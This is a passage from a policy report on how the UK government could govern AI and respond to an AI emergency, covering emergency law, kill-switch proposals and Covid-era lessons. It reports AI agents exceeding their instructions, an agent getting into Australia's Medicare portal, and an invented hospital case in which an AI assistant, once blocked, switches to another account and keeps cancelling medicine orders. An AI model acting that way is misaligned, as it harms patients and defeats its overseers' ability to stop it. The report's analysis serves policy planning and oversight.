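Still, the difference between a standing committee and an emergency one depends partly on how ministers use it. Burnham could convene the AI committee at short notice, and its decisions would bind ministers as COBR's do. But it would lack COBR's established arrangements for gathering reports from departments and bringing in operational agencies, unless he borrowed them.

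In some ways a standing committee suits Clark's proposal better than a copy of COBR would, because much of what he wanted was early planning for changes to the economy and work, which a committee that meets regularly can do. It could also prepare for recursive self-improvement by agreeing in advance what evidence would worry ministers and who would call the companies. In his announcement, Burnham did not mention Clark's idea or commit the committee to any of this.

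### What changed after Bletchley

The events of November 2026 resembled those of May 2023. Burnham consulted, or planned to consult, the same three men whom Sunak had met in Downing Street. Both prime ministers then warned about losing control of AI and tried to bring other governments together. Sunak had said companies should not mark their own homework, and Burnham made the same point in his third guardrail. The Institute was there to advise Burnham because Sunak's government had created it.

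Both Taskforces also started with a focus on growth. Ministers set up the first in April 2023 mainly to build British AI and use it in public services, but its priorities shifted to safety within months. By October 2026, Narayan was describing the second Taskforce's work as both seizing AI's potential and making the country resilient to its risks. This Taskforce kept both aims, whereas in 2023 the government separated them by moving the safety work into the new Institute.

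The danger ministers described had changed more than their methods had. At Bletchley, much of the concern was about people misusing models, for example to plan a biological attack, while loss of control seemed a distant possibility. By autumn 2026, Narayan could tell Parliament about agents that had already exceeded their instructions, and the Institute was reporting on companies that used AI to build AI. Testing a model before release still helps against both dangers, but it comes too late if the harm happens while the developer is building or testing the model. Most of the summer's incidents would have fallen outside the 2023 testing agreement, which did not say how early in development a government should begin testing.

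The government also had more resources than in 2023. Ministers gave the first Taskforce £100 million. The Prime Minister's Office said the latest Budget had added £500 million for tests of frontier models, cyber defences that use AI, and better protection for public services such as schools and hospitals. The last Spending Review had already provided £200 million. The £500 million is not directly comparable with the Taskforce's £100 million, because it covers far more than research on models. But in 2023 the government had no minister for AI attending Cabinet and no funded programme for responding to agents that cause harm.

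The government's relationship with AI companies had changed much less. On 30 November Burnham "asked" them to be transparent and responsible and offered the Institute's help with independent evaluation, but they could decline both the request and the offer.

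## What could ministers legally do in an AI emergency?

*Part 2 Emergency powers* of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers a general power to make temporary laws very quickly in an emergency, so they would not have to rely on requests. Parliament passed the Act after the fuel protests, floods and foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2000 and 2001. It does not mention AI, but ministers could use the power on an AI company as readily as on a water company. The difficulties are about when they can use it and whom their orders can reach.

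### Emergency powers under the 2004 Act

Part 2 defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the United Kingdom, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare means loss of life, illness or injury, homelessness, damage to property, or disruption to supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel, or to communications, transport or health services. The cause does not matter, and the event can take place abroad. If an AI system shut down enough hospitals, that would therefore count as an emergency, just as it would if a flood did so.

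The national security heading is narrower because it covers only war and terrorism. If a foreign state stole a dangerous model, ministers would probably have to show that the theft also threatened lives or services.

Official notes to the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* set out three conditions for using the power. An emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur. New rules must be necessary to deal with it, and the need for them must be urgent. Ministers can meet the second condition even if another law already covers the same ground, as long as relying on that law, or checking whether they could, would risk serious delay. This could matter a good deal for AI. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, described the existing law on AI as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody co-ordinating them.

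If ministers meet the conditions, the King can make emergency regulations on their advice through an Order in Council. If that would take too long, the prime minister or a secretary of state can make them alone. Whoever makes the regulations must describe the emergency and declare that they are proportionate and compatible with human rights.

The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. Ministers can use them to seize property, ban activities, override other laws, and give a named person the power to issue orders, even spoken ones. The main limits are on how long the regulations last and how harshly ministers can punish people who break them.

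| Subject | Limit on emergency regulations |
|---|---|
| Duration | They lapse after 30 days at most, though ministers can make new ones |
| Approval | They lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament, unless both Houses approve them |
| Changes | The two Houses, acting together, can amend or end them at any time |
| Recall | If either House is away for more than five days, it must return within that time |
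| Punishment | At most three months in prison or a fine at level 5, the top of the standard scale |
| Forbidden content | Compulsory military service, bans on strikes, changes to criminal procedure, and amendments to the Human Rights Act or to Part 2 itself |

Courts can also strike down the regulations if they breach someone's rights. This applies even where the regulations override an Act of Parliament, because they count as secondary legislation under the Human Rights Act.

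These are strong powers for an emergency that has started, but ministers would find them hard to use early. Suppose a developer reported, before anyone had come to harm, that its model had begun designing its own successors. Ministers would have to be satisfied that an emergency was about to occur and that it threatened one of the kinds of harm listed in the Act. The AI Security Institute warned Andy Burnham that evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it had begun. By the time ministers could readily justify using the Act, they might have very little time left to respond.

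### An invented case: a model disrupts hospitals

The following case is invented. Most hospitals in England use an AI assistant that books scans, orders medicines and assigns beds. It runs on a general-purpose model that a Californian company operates in US data centres. About 20 hospitals use a different version, which runs on an open model from the same developer that a British software firm has downloaded and hosts in a data centre outside London. Overnight the developer releases an update, which the British firm installs automatically. By Tuesday morning both versions are cancelling medicine orders that they wrongly treat as duplicates. When staff block the assistant's account, it finds another and carries on. By ten o'clock several hospitals have stopped routine surgery.

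A hospital needs no special law to disconnect the assistant from its own systems. If some hospitals hesitate, the health secretary can order them to do it, because the National Health Service Act 2006 allows emergency directions to health service bodies. COBR might agree to the order, but the health secretary would issue it. This step probably prevents most of the harm. However, a hospital can disconnect only the software it knows about, and its pharmacy system, bought from another company, may also rely on the model. The health secretary cannot use this power to direct the developer.

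To find out what went wrong, the AI Security Institute would ask the developer what the update had changed. The developer would very likely help, since its reputation was at stake, and the emergency might end there if it quickly withdrew the update. But if its lawyers told it to say nothing, the Institute could not force it to answer, and other regulators would also find that difficult. The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that the law does not target the companies that create AI systems, and that they have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations using them.

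By the afternoon, ministers could make emergency regulations under the 2004 Act. Disruption to health services on this scale would fit the Act's definition of an emergency, and the urgency would be obvious. The prime minister could sign regulations that required the British software firm to shut down its copy of the assistant, the data centre to disconnect the firm's servers if the firm refused, and every organisation in England to stop using the assistant. The regulations could also require the developer's London office to hand over any records it held. Ministers would have to appoint a co-ordinator for each region affected. If the fault had spread to Scottish hospitals, they would have to consult the Scottish government first, unless there was no time.

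The main model runs on computers in the United States. Ministers could write the regulations to cover anyone supplying the model to people in Britain, but an American court would be unlikely to enforce them. In practice, ministers could act against what the developer had in Britain, such as staff, bank accounts and contracts. They could also order British internet companies to block the service, but this would take time to arrange and would cut off every bank, charity and laboratory that used the model safely.

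The remaining option would be to ask the American government for help. British officials have recently had to depend on Washington for access to frontier models. According to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing these models, and the Institute had only just resumed its tests by October 2026. An American government would have good reasons to help in a hospital emergency, but British ministers could not order it to.

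Anyone who had downloaded the open version could still run it. The regulations could make running it a crime, but officials would have no list of who had a copy, and they would have no power over copies outside Britain.

If ministers laid the regulations before Parliament on the Wednesday, both Houses would have to approve them by the end of the following Tuesday. Even with approval, the regulations would lapse within 30 days of being made. That is probably long enough to repair a hospital's computers, but settling how hospitals should use such models in future would take much longer and need ordinary legislation.

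This case partly supports the officials who told MPs in 2023 that regulators seemed to have enough powers. The harm reached patients through British hospitals, which ministers can already give orders to, and the most useful order was to disconnect the assistant. Existing law is much less effective against the company that caused the problem, and it gave nobody the right to examine the update before the hospitals started using it.

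### The case for new emergency powers

On 30 September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), the think tank that had objected when officials classed AI as a chronic risk, published a study of how the government would cope with an AI security incident. *Preparing for AI security incidents* concluded that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", according to Whittaker's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. CLTR thought AI companies' voluntary promises were too fragile to make up for this.

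They proposed a framework based on the government's approach to biological security, with four functions:

1. Anticipation: the government gets information about threats from frontier AI, so that it can assess them and plan for different scenarios.
2. Prevention: government and companies take proportionate steps against the threats they know about.
3. Preparation: officials regularly test how the whole of society would respond, and leading AI companies take part.
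4. Response: ministers have strong legal powers to get fast, decisive action from AI companies during an incident.

For the fourth function, the study recommended adding three emergency powers to Labour's promised AI bill. These would let ministers obtain information from AI companies, direct the companies' actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. Companies would also have to report serious incidents. Outside the bill, the study recommended publishing a national strategy for AI security, like the one for biological security. TIME suggested that the proposals might interest other countries with limited jurisdiction over AI companies.

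Under the 2004 Act, ministers could do all three of these things inside Britain if the emergency was serious enough, so the claim that they lack the necessary powers is, taken literally, too strong. But they would have to write the rules while hospitals were failing, with lawyers who might never have thought about what to put in an order to an AI developer. A dedicated law could settle in advance who may give the order, what records a company must keep and how quickly it must answer. It could also set penalties large enough to worry a company, which the 2004 Act's prison sentences of up to three months for individuals may not do.

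The think tank's argument is even stronger for anticipation and prevention, because ministers cannot use emergency regulations to collect information year after year in case something happens. Anyone deciding whether to cut off a model needs to know beforehand which hospitals depend on it, and the 2004 Act provides no regular way to find out.

Ministers have sometimes chosen other laws over the Civil Contingencies Act, even in a clear emergency. The British Association of Social Workers' guide *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* gives two examples from the pandemic. The government used other legislation to relax councils' duties in adult social care and to suspend some legal protections for children in care.

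The study's proposals have the same weakness as those in the invented case. A power to direct companies would be most useful against a developer with a large British business. Google DeepMind is American-owned but has its headquarters in London, so ministers could put pressure on it in many ways. They would have few ways to put pressure on a developer with no British office, and could do hardly anything about a model that people had already downloaded.

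### What the Commons committee recommended

A year later the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion. Its inquiry began on 13 October 2026 with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes how MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and heard from the Institute and senior officials. Parliament published the inquiry's first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. The committee's members, who come from three parties, identified ten gaps in the law, three of which bear directly on an emergency.

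The first is access to models. The committee called the Institute's work invaluable, but wanted access to rest on statutory powers instead of voluntary co-operation. In the hospital case, such powers might have let the Institute test the update before Tuesday morning, although it could not test every update to every model. They would at least have let it demand a copy on Tuesday afternoon.

The committee wanted companies to have a legal duty to report AI incidents. The disclosures of that summer had been voluntary, and no general rule on AI incidents required companies to make them.

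The third gap is the lack of what the committee calls a "power to stop". The committee found that the government lacks powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The 2004 Act does not fill this gap when the Institute and a developer merely disagree about whether a model is safe to release, because such a disagreement is not an emergency under the Act.

The other gaps mostly concern what companies do before anything goes wrong. The committee wanted controls on how developers train models and use them internally, evidence of safety before release, and independent checks on companies' claims. It treated "irreversible release", where a developer lets people download a model, as a separate problem that needs stronger safeguards. It also wanted clear definitions of acceptable risk, protection for whistleblowers, and better routes to compensation.

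The committee thought no single law would be enough. It suggested targeted rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It also wrote that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". That is a little too pessimistic about companies with British offices and customers, but about right for open models from China, which the committee singled out as easy to adopt and difficult to control once released.

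By early December 2026 the government had not published a formal response to the committee's report. Ministers normally have two months to reply to a select committee, so the response would be due in January 2027. Byrne, who chairs the committee, thought Burnham had taken up many of its principles when he announced his four guardrails on 30 November. The guardrails on incident reporting and independent checks do overlap with the report. But Burnham wanted to pursue them through an international agreement, whereas the report deals mainly with British law. None of his guardrails gives a government the power to stop a release. A week after the announcement, Jonathan Reynolds rejected compulsory testing, which informally answered one of the committee's main concerns.

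### What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add

The AI bill that the think tank hoped to shape had still not appeared, so the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill became the main place for new rules. The government introduced it on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). It would update the 2018 regulations on the security of computer systems. Its long title, as published by UK Parliament, covers systems "used or relied on in connection with the carrying on of essential activities". The services it protects include hospitals.

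The bill would bring more companies under the rules. The UK Government's April 2025 *Cyber Security and Resilience Policy Statement* set out plans to cover managed service providers, which run computer systems for other organisations. Regulators would also be able to designate "critical suppliers", whose failure could disrupt an essential service. In the hospital case, the British software firm might fall into either group, and the data centre would have duties of its own. The Californian developer might also count as a critical supplier, at least on Smith's reading of the government's AI clause.

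Organisations covered by the bill would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours of learning of it, and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Business Quarter explains that both the regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre would receive these reports. Organisations would have to report significant security breaches even if no service had yet stopped working. That would be useful with AI agents, which may get into a system well before they damage it.

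Data centres, managed service providers and some digital companies would also have to warn customers whom an incident had probably harmed, but this duty would apply only once they had sent the regulator their full report. If a company used all the time allowed, a hospital that needed a warning within the first hour could wait three days for it.

Deadlines also depend on somebody noticing the incident. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that mandatory reporting would have little effect unless organisations also monitored what their agents were doing. She gave the example of an OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal, an incident that took months to come to light. She also said the rules would depend on how ministers defined "frontier" and "incident". Her company sells monitoring products, but her point is sound, because a 24-hour limit that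 starts when an organisation becomes aware of an incident has no effect until then.

The government's own AI amendments, which Narayan announced in October, were meant to deal with loss of control as well as attacks by people using AI. They would cover the reporting and review of serious incidents, which is close to what the committee wanted, but ministers still had to write the detailed rules. The amendments of 19 October also limited information sharing abroad to countries in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Telecompaper. The alliance includes the United States, so officials could still share their findings with the country where most frontier developers are based.

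Another set of government amendments comes closer to letting ministers restrict an AI model. In August, the government proposed new wording for ministers' directions to cover circumstances "involving a risk to national security interests" (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) describes the late amendments as a way to restrict risky technology suppliers. Ministers might be able to use such a power to keep a particular AI product out of hospitals or power stations, but it would not cover the same product in an ordinary office or on someone's phone.

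The bill was close to becoming law at the start of December, with the Lords due to examine the Commons' changes on the 7th. Work on it had taken more than five years, but a Lords committee on national resilience still thought it too weak. *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that the peers wanted the rules to cover more organisations and wanted regulators to have enough resources to enforce them.

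The bill's main limitation for AI is its focus on essential services. It would not cover a developer that supplied none of these services, however dangerous its model. It is also not designed to control how companies train models, use them in their own research or decide to release them. Most of the ten gaps the committee identified would therefore remain after the bill became law.

Smith objects to the breadth of the AI clause and the lack of debate on it. Her complaint about debate is fair, because the most important decisions would come later, in rules that Parliament rarely rejects. But a law that named particular tests or types of model in 2026 would soon be out of date. Ministers could reduce the risk of abuse by putting the limits in the Act itself, such as which companies they can inspect and what would justify a penalty, and leaving only the technical details for later rules.

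### A power to switch AI off

Some members of Parliament wanted a more drastic power in the bill. Before the Commons debated it in June 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an AI security or operational emergency. *Alex Sobel's amendment* would have let ministers create these powers through regulations, so they would not have existed as soon as the bill passed.

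In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones made a similar proposal, which the press called an AI "kill switch". He described it as a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it damaged critical infrastructure (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). In October, Richard Wainwright of Okta, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, also wanted the government to consider kill switches. In mid-November, the Commons committee still listed the lack of a power to halt deployment as a gap.

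A kill switch would have a clear advantage over the 2004 Act, because data centres could install the equipment and rehearse its use, and an official could give the order within minutes. But it would work only on computers in Britain. In the hospital case, it would stop the version used by the 20 hospitals and leave the main model running in the United States.

Shutting down a whole data centre to stop one AI system could also do a lot of damage. The same building might hold patient records, so closing it could make matters worse for hospitals. Sobel's wording at least let ministers target the AI system instead of the building. Defenders also use AI models. Smith notes that in October someone used OpenAI's tools to find a weakness in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. If ministers cut off a leading model during a cyber attack, defenders might lose their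 best tool for finding out how the attackers got in.

The critics in Kelly's article thought Britain also needed to depend less on foreign technology. That would bring more companies under ministers' legal powers, but in June the Commons voted 255 to 77 against a clause requiring the government to publish a strategy for digital sovereignty, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

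A permanent power to switch off computers is also open to abuse. Newspapers, messaging services and campaign groups all use data centres, so a minister who could close a data centre by declaring an AI emergency could use that power to silence critics. Ministers can already do something similar under the 2004 Act, but only for a short time and subject to scrutiny by Parliament and the courts. A kill-switch law could adopt those limits. An order would lapse after a few days unless both Houses approved it, and a court could overturn it sooner.

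## What did the pandemic show about crisis committees and taskforces?

A legal power to shut something down is useful only if ministers meet in time to use it, and Covid-19 is the best-documented British test of whether they do. From January 2020 the government managed the pandemic first through COBR and then through Cabinet committees, and it set up a taskforce to obtain vaccines. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, has since taken evidence from many of the people responsible.

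The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, covered the years before the pandemic. Starmer (2024), then prime minister, told Parliament that the report found the country under-prepared and concluded that planning and policy in all four nations had failed their citizens (*Thursday 18th July 2024*). The first of the Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* is that each government should have fewer bodies preparing for such emergencies, and that the core ones should include a single Cabinet-level committee.

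### COBR's first two months

The government's scientific advisers in SAGE first met about the virus on 22 January 2020, and COBR met two days later. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, chaired COBR because his department led on pandemics. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, missed the first five meetings and chaired his first on 2 March.

In *Expert Report for the UK Covid-19 Public Inquiry*, Thomas (2023), a former civil servant at the Institute for Government, thought it defensible for a prime minister to let someone else chair COBR until the scale of an incident is clear. But Thomas also thought the whole government was more likely to respond quickly if the prime minister chaired. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, concluded that Johnson should have been chairing COBR by 18 February at the latest.

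Hancock told the Inquiry that his department had to do work that belonged to other departments or the centre of government. Patrick Vallance, then the chief scientific adviser, wrote in his private notes that January that Hancock was "desperate to own & lead" the response. Both may be true, since Hancock could have wanted control of a job that was too big for his department. According to Nathoo, who covered the report for the BBC, Hallett also said that Hancock repeatedly assured the Cabinet that Britain was well prepared, and that Johnson was too optimistic that the virus would come to nothing.

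Hallett called the lead-department system "fatally flawed" for responding to the pandemic. She had already recommended abolishing it for emergencies that affect the whole of society and putting the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them.

COBR decided to impose the first lockdown in March 2020. Thomas understood that Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, was not at that meeting. The Cabinet discussed the decision only after the public had heard it. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports that the delay in locking down could have led to more than 20,000 deaths. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) concludes that all four governments often did "too little, too late". Lockdowns saved lives, but they had become inevitable because of the governments' own failures.

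### Why ministers moved on from COBR

By March, officials doubted that COBR alone could handle the work. Helen MacNamara, the deputy cabinet secretary, recalled worries that the wrong people were in the room and that too many groups were having similar conversations. The government had no structure for a long crisis, so officials had to design one while the virus spread.

On 13 March 2020 the cabinet secretary, Mark Sedwill, advised Johnson to set up four Ministerial Implementation Groups, for health, public services, the economy and international matters. They had the status of Cabinet committees, and their chairs met Johnson at 9.15 each morning. COBR officially remained responsible for strategic decisions, but it stopped meeting regularly in May. The Institute for Government counts 20 COBR meetings on Covid-19 that year.

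The four groups lasted about ten weeks. Their remits overlapped, and three of the four chairs ran the department most concerned with their group's work. Munira Mirza, who led Johnson's policy unit, worried that the health department was overwhelmed. But Hancock chaired the health group, so the other ministers had little chance to question him about ventilators and protective equipment. Michael Gove, the Cabinet Office minister, agreed that a department risked marking its own homework, the phrase Sunak later used about AI companies. Thomas advises choosing a senior minister from outside the department as chair.

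In May, MacNamara and Johnson's principal private secretary reviewed the arrangements and proposed replacing them with two Cabinet committees, Covid-S for strategy and Covid-O for operations. This structure was based on a pair of committees used to prepare for leaving the European Union. A new Cabinet Office unit, the Covid-19 Taskforce (separate from the Vaccine Taskforce), gathered analysis from across government and prepared the decisions.

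| Forum | Main period | Chair | Role | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COBR | 24 January to May 2020 | Hancock, then Johnson from 2 March | Early co-ordination; the first lockdown | Designed for short emergencies |
| Ministerial Implementation Groups | 16 March to 28 May 2020 | Hancock, Gove, Sunak and the foreign secretary, Dominic Raab | Running four areas of the response | Overlapping remits; ministers scrutinising their own departments |
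| Covid-S | From 4 June 2020 | Johnson | Overall strategy | Few ministers involved |
| Covid-O | From 29 May 2020 | Usually Gove | Delivery; the second lockdown in England | The Cabinet heard of major decisions late |

Case (2023), in *Corporate Witness Statement of Simon Case*, warned that the arrangements on paper will often have differed from what happened. Johnson called the structures "effective, strong and resilient" in his written evidence, but at the hearing he said the system had been "all too diffuse" and that people needed to know which meetings were for discussion and which were for decisions.

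### What the new committees did not fix

Hallett found that Covid-S and Covid-O worked better than the groups they replaced. The two committees also concentrated decisions among very few people. An even smaller group, the Quad, decided how to ease the first lockdown before the formal committees approved the plan. Cabinet ministers learned of the second lockdown a few hours before the public announcement, when newspapers and broadcasters were already discussing it.

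This removed a useful check. MacNamara described spending time stopping bad ideas, including a plan to experiment with reopening schools under different conditions in different places without telling anyone why. She also said that ministers gave little thought to how lockdowns would affect domestic abuse, and linked this to how few women took part. The Welsh government showed that collective decision-making was practical, at least for a small Cabinet. Its ministers took most decisions together throughout the pandemic, and Hallett found only two occasions when the first minister had to settle a disagreement himself.

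The information ministers used had a similar weakness. COBR's early reports contained few figures and little insight. In March officials replaced them with a Covid-19 Dashboard, and ministers agreed to discuss only the data on it. This made it harder to pick figures to suit an argument. But in the early months ministers sometimes overlooked harms that were difficult to count, such as what children lost by missing school.

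Thomas's account of the later months suggests that the committees' design was only part of the problem. He thought decision-making looked confused from May to December 2020, although Covid-S and Covid-O were operating for nearly all of that time. The health department wanted to limit infections, the Treasury wanted to reopen the economy, and nobody at the centre was strong enough to make them agree. He counts the "eat out to help out" scheme, which subsidised restaurant meals, among the resulting mistakes. The most stable period began in early 2021. By then the Covid-19 Taskforce had become better at settling disputes between departments, but ministers also had a vaccine to plan around.

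### What Hallett recommended

Hallett still wanted COBR to manage the start of a pandemic, because a government that contains the virus does not need a larger structure. But she found no plan for recognising when a short emergency had become a long one. She recommended that governments decide in advance how they will recognise this, and that COBR then hand over to a strategy group and an operational group. She also wanted the Cabinet properly involved whenever time allowed, and a minister present to speak for vulnerable people.

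Hallett also recommended formal arrangements for someone to stand in for the prime minister. When Johnson went into intensive care in April 2020, Raab stood in for him with no written guidance and what he called "pretty sparse" contingency plans. Hallett said decision-making had continued through good fortune, because ministers had already taken the biggest decisions of that spring.

In its March 2026 response, the UK government accepted the two-committee model, made it the default in its crisis doctrine and added principles for taskforces. According to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 25th March 2026* (2026), the devolved governments should be invited to COBR and taskforce meetings where relevant.

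Northern Ireland's experience shows the risk of relying on such plans. More than 800 civil servants there had trained to run an emergency hub in case Britain left the European Union without a deal. The government decided to activate its crisis arrangements in March 2020, but by the next day only one person had volunteered to staff the hub. It opened nine days later.

### What the Vaccine Taskforce achieved

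In April and May 2020 ministers gave three urgent jobs to outsiders. Paul Deighton took charge of protective equipment, Dido Harding of testing and tracing, and Kate Bingham of vaccines. Bingham had the most obvious success. Hello Rayo's *Covid-19 vaccine rollout a “success story”* reports that the public began receiving an effective vaccine within a year of the first case in January 2020. It also cites one study's estimate that the rate of vaccination in England and Scotland saved nearly half a million lives. Healthcare Management's *Covid vaccine 'an extraordinary feat' but trust must be rebuilt, inquiry finds* reports that about 132 million doses were given in 2021. By June 2022 about 87% of people over 12 had received two doses.

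The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 4 Chair's Statement* praises the Taskforce's work as excellent, but lists it as one of several causes of the vaccine programme's success. British science and clinical research were already strong, and the medicines regulator found new ways to assess vaccines quickly. The government also funded development "at risk", which means paying before anyone knows whether a vaccine will work. This saves months if the vaccine succeeds, but the money is lost if it fails. Starmer (2026), in *Thursday 16th April 2026*, added that each nation had a public health system that could reach the whole population, which Bingham's team did not have to build.

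Bingham's goal was also easy to measure, because a regulator either authorises a vaccine or does not, and officials can count the doses. Harding's job was harder to define, because tracing contacts does little good unless those people then stay at home. Thomas argued in March 2021 that test and trace had gaps in policy as well as operational failings. Harding was an energetic outsider too, so appointing one does not explain Bingham's success.

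The 2026 press release for Andy Burnham's AI Taskforce described the Vaccine Taskforce as having a direct line to the prime minister. In Thomas's account, however, it reported to the business department, and from March 2021 to the business and health departments jointly. Harding, by contrast, reported to the prime minister and the cabinet secretary until December 2020. Bingham may well have had Johnson's personal support, but her formal reporting line was more ordinary than the press release implies.

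### Keeping the expertise

Bingham told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that ministers had needed her team because nobody in government knew how to develop, manufacture and launch a vaccine, or had the necessary relationships with industry (hearing transcript, *21 January 2025*, 2025). She also criticised the civil service's habit of hiring management consultants, because officials who always buy in expertise never develop their own.

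A temporary taskforce can leave the same gap when its members leave. The UK Health Security Agency (2025), the public body that protects England from infectious disease, told the Inquiry that it now brings together expertise from the Vaccine Taskforce and several other organisations. That is the agency's own description, and it may have inherited the taskforce's work but may not have kept the people who negotiated with the manufacturers. A closing submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) complained of manufacturing failures and warned that relying entirely on mRNA, the technology behind some of the most successful Covid-19 vaccines, would prepare the country for the last emergency instead of the next.

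Thomas describes a better example from animal disease. The government handled the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001 badly and abolished the agriculture ministry. The department that replaced it gave the chief veterinary officer clear command in a crisis, kept staffing consistent and more or less protected the budget. It also held regular exercises, some required by law. When the disease returned in 2007, officials still made mistakes but corrected them faster.

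The AI Safety Institute improved on its model, the Vaccine Taskforce, by following this example more closely. It kept the 2023 AI taskforce's researchers and chair.

### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Ministers compared their AI taskforces with the vaccine taskforce in 2023 and again in 2026. Hallett was investigating a pandemic, so applying her findings about committees to AI is an inference, though some of them fit quite well. Burnham chairs the AI Cabinet Committee himself, which avoids the problem of a minister scrutinising his own department. Hallett's case for Cabinet Office leadership could also apply to an AI emergency that has no lead department. However, the government has not explained how its several AI bodies fit together, and overlapping groups like these failed after ten weeks in 2020.

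The start of an emergency is likely to be much harder to recognise with AI than in a pandemic, because loss of control over AI has no equivalent of a patient count. In January 2020 scientists could identify the virus and doctors could count patients, but the prime minister still did not chair COBR until more than five weeks after its first meeting.

The Welsh government had a partial solution to this problem. In May 2020 it published a set of indicators, called "circuit breakers", that would make ministers consider bringing restrictions back. When infections crossed those levels in the autumn, the indicators formed part of the advice for a short lockdown that October. British ministers could agree similar indicators for AI, such as the share of a company's research that AI leads, or the number of AI agents escaping their limits. The thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary, but ministers would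 at least have argued about them before the emergency.

During the pandemic, much of the data came from the NHS and other public bodies, and more than 350 scientists contributed to SAGE's work over two years. Researchers outside government could also study the virus and dispute the official advice. With frontier AI, the companies hold most of the information about unreleased models and can decide how much of it to share. A government dashboard for AI risk might therefore depend on the firms it was meant to monitor for its most important figures.

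Vaccine makers also knew more about their products than the government did, but they had to show the regulator their trial results before putting a vaccine on general sale. Bingham could therefore concentrate on obtaining vaccines while a separate body with legal powers decided whether they were safe enough to use. Ministers copied her taskforce for AI without creating an equivalent regulator, so the Institute has had to rely on AI companies agreeing to provide the kind of evidence that the medicines regulator could legally require.

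An AI taskforce also has no single product to buy, because no company sells a method that guarantees a model will stay under control. Paying in advance for several candidate methods would help only if someone could tell which had worked. The vaccine approach suits narrower jobs better, such as paying for tools to repair weaknesses in government software and counting the repairs, as the government's pilot programmes have done. That would make hospitals and benefit offices safer from attack, but ministers would still not know whether a developer could control its next model.

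Ministers could also find legal authority more easily for Covid-19 than they could for AI. They imposed lockdowns in England through regulations under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which Parliament had written with infectious disease in mind. For AI, they would have to show that the situation fell under the Civil Contingencies Act or laws on other subjects. Using the 1984 Act was fast, but it meant that ministers took major decisions through secondary legislation with little scrutiny from Parliament, which was one of Hallett's reasons for wanting the full Cabinet involved.

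The government also agreed in 2020 that there was an emergency, even when departments disagreed about what to do. AI differs from the virus because ministers want more of it. A conflict like the one Thomas saw between health and the economy could therefore arise earlier, over whether there is an emergency at all. If the Institute reported a dangerous model, the AI Cabinet Committee would have to consider restricting a technology that it also exists to promote.

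## Can ad hoc bodies govern a technology that changes this fast?

Britain's ad hoc bodies have learned about AI quickly, but they cannot control the companies that make it. Ministers set them up within weeks, hired people who understand frontier models and gave them new tasks as the technology changed. Parliament would have struggled to do any of that by passing laws. But a body that finds a danger cannot order a company to remove it, and a later prime minister can close the body. Most people in the debate accept this but disagree about whether Britain also needs a law, and what the law should create.

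### What ministers gain by not waiting for Parliament

The AI Security Institute is the best evidence for acting without an Act of Parliament. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call it "highly effective" in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). Its tests of unreleased models have found dozens of vulnerabilities, and safety non-profits around the world use its testing tools. It has also attracted top technical staff despite paying less than companies do. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

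If ministers had waited for Labour's promised AI bill before hiring anyone, they would have had no testers of their own when AI agents started exceeding their instructions in the summer of 2026.

The government founded the Institute to build its own expertise. After the Institute had spent two years testing, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* promised "hard numbers" for a debate that had often relied on speculation.

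A body close to the prime minister can also get other departments to act. Andy Burnham announced a review of every department's cyber defences three days after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. In the University of Salford's *Expert comment* (2026), Richard Whittle, a professor of AI and public policy, welcomed Kanishka Narayan's appointment as minister for AI, calling it further recognition that AI was a key policy challenge.

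Ministers can change an ad hoc body's direction just as quickly. As technology secretary, Kyle (2025) announced the Institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference and explained the change ten days later in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. If an Act had fixed the Institute's purpose, he might have needed Parliament's approval first.

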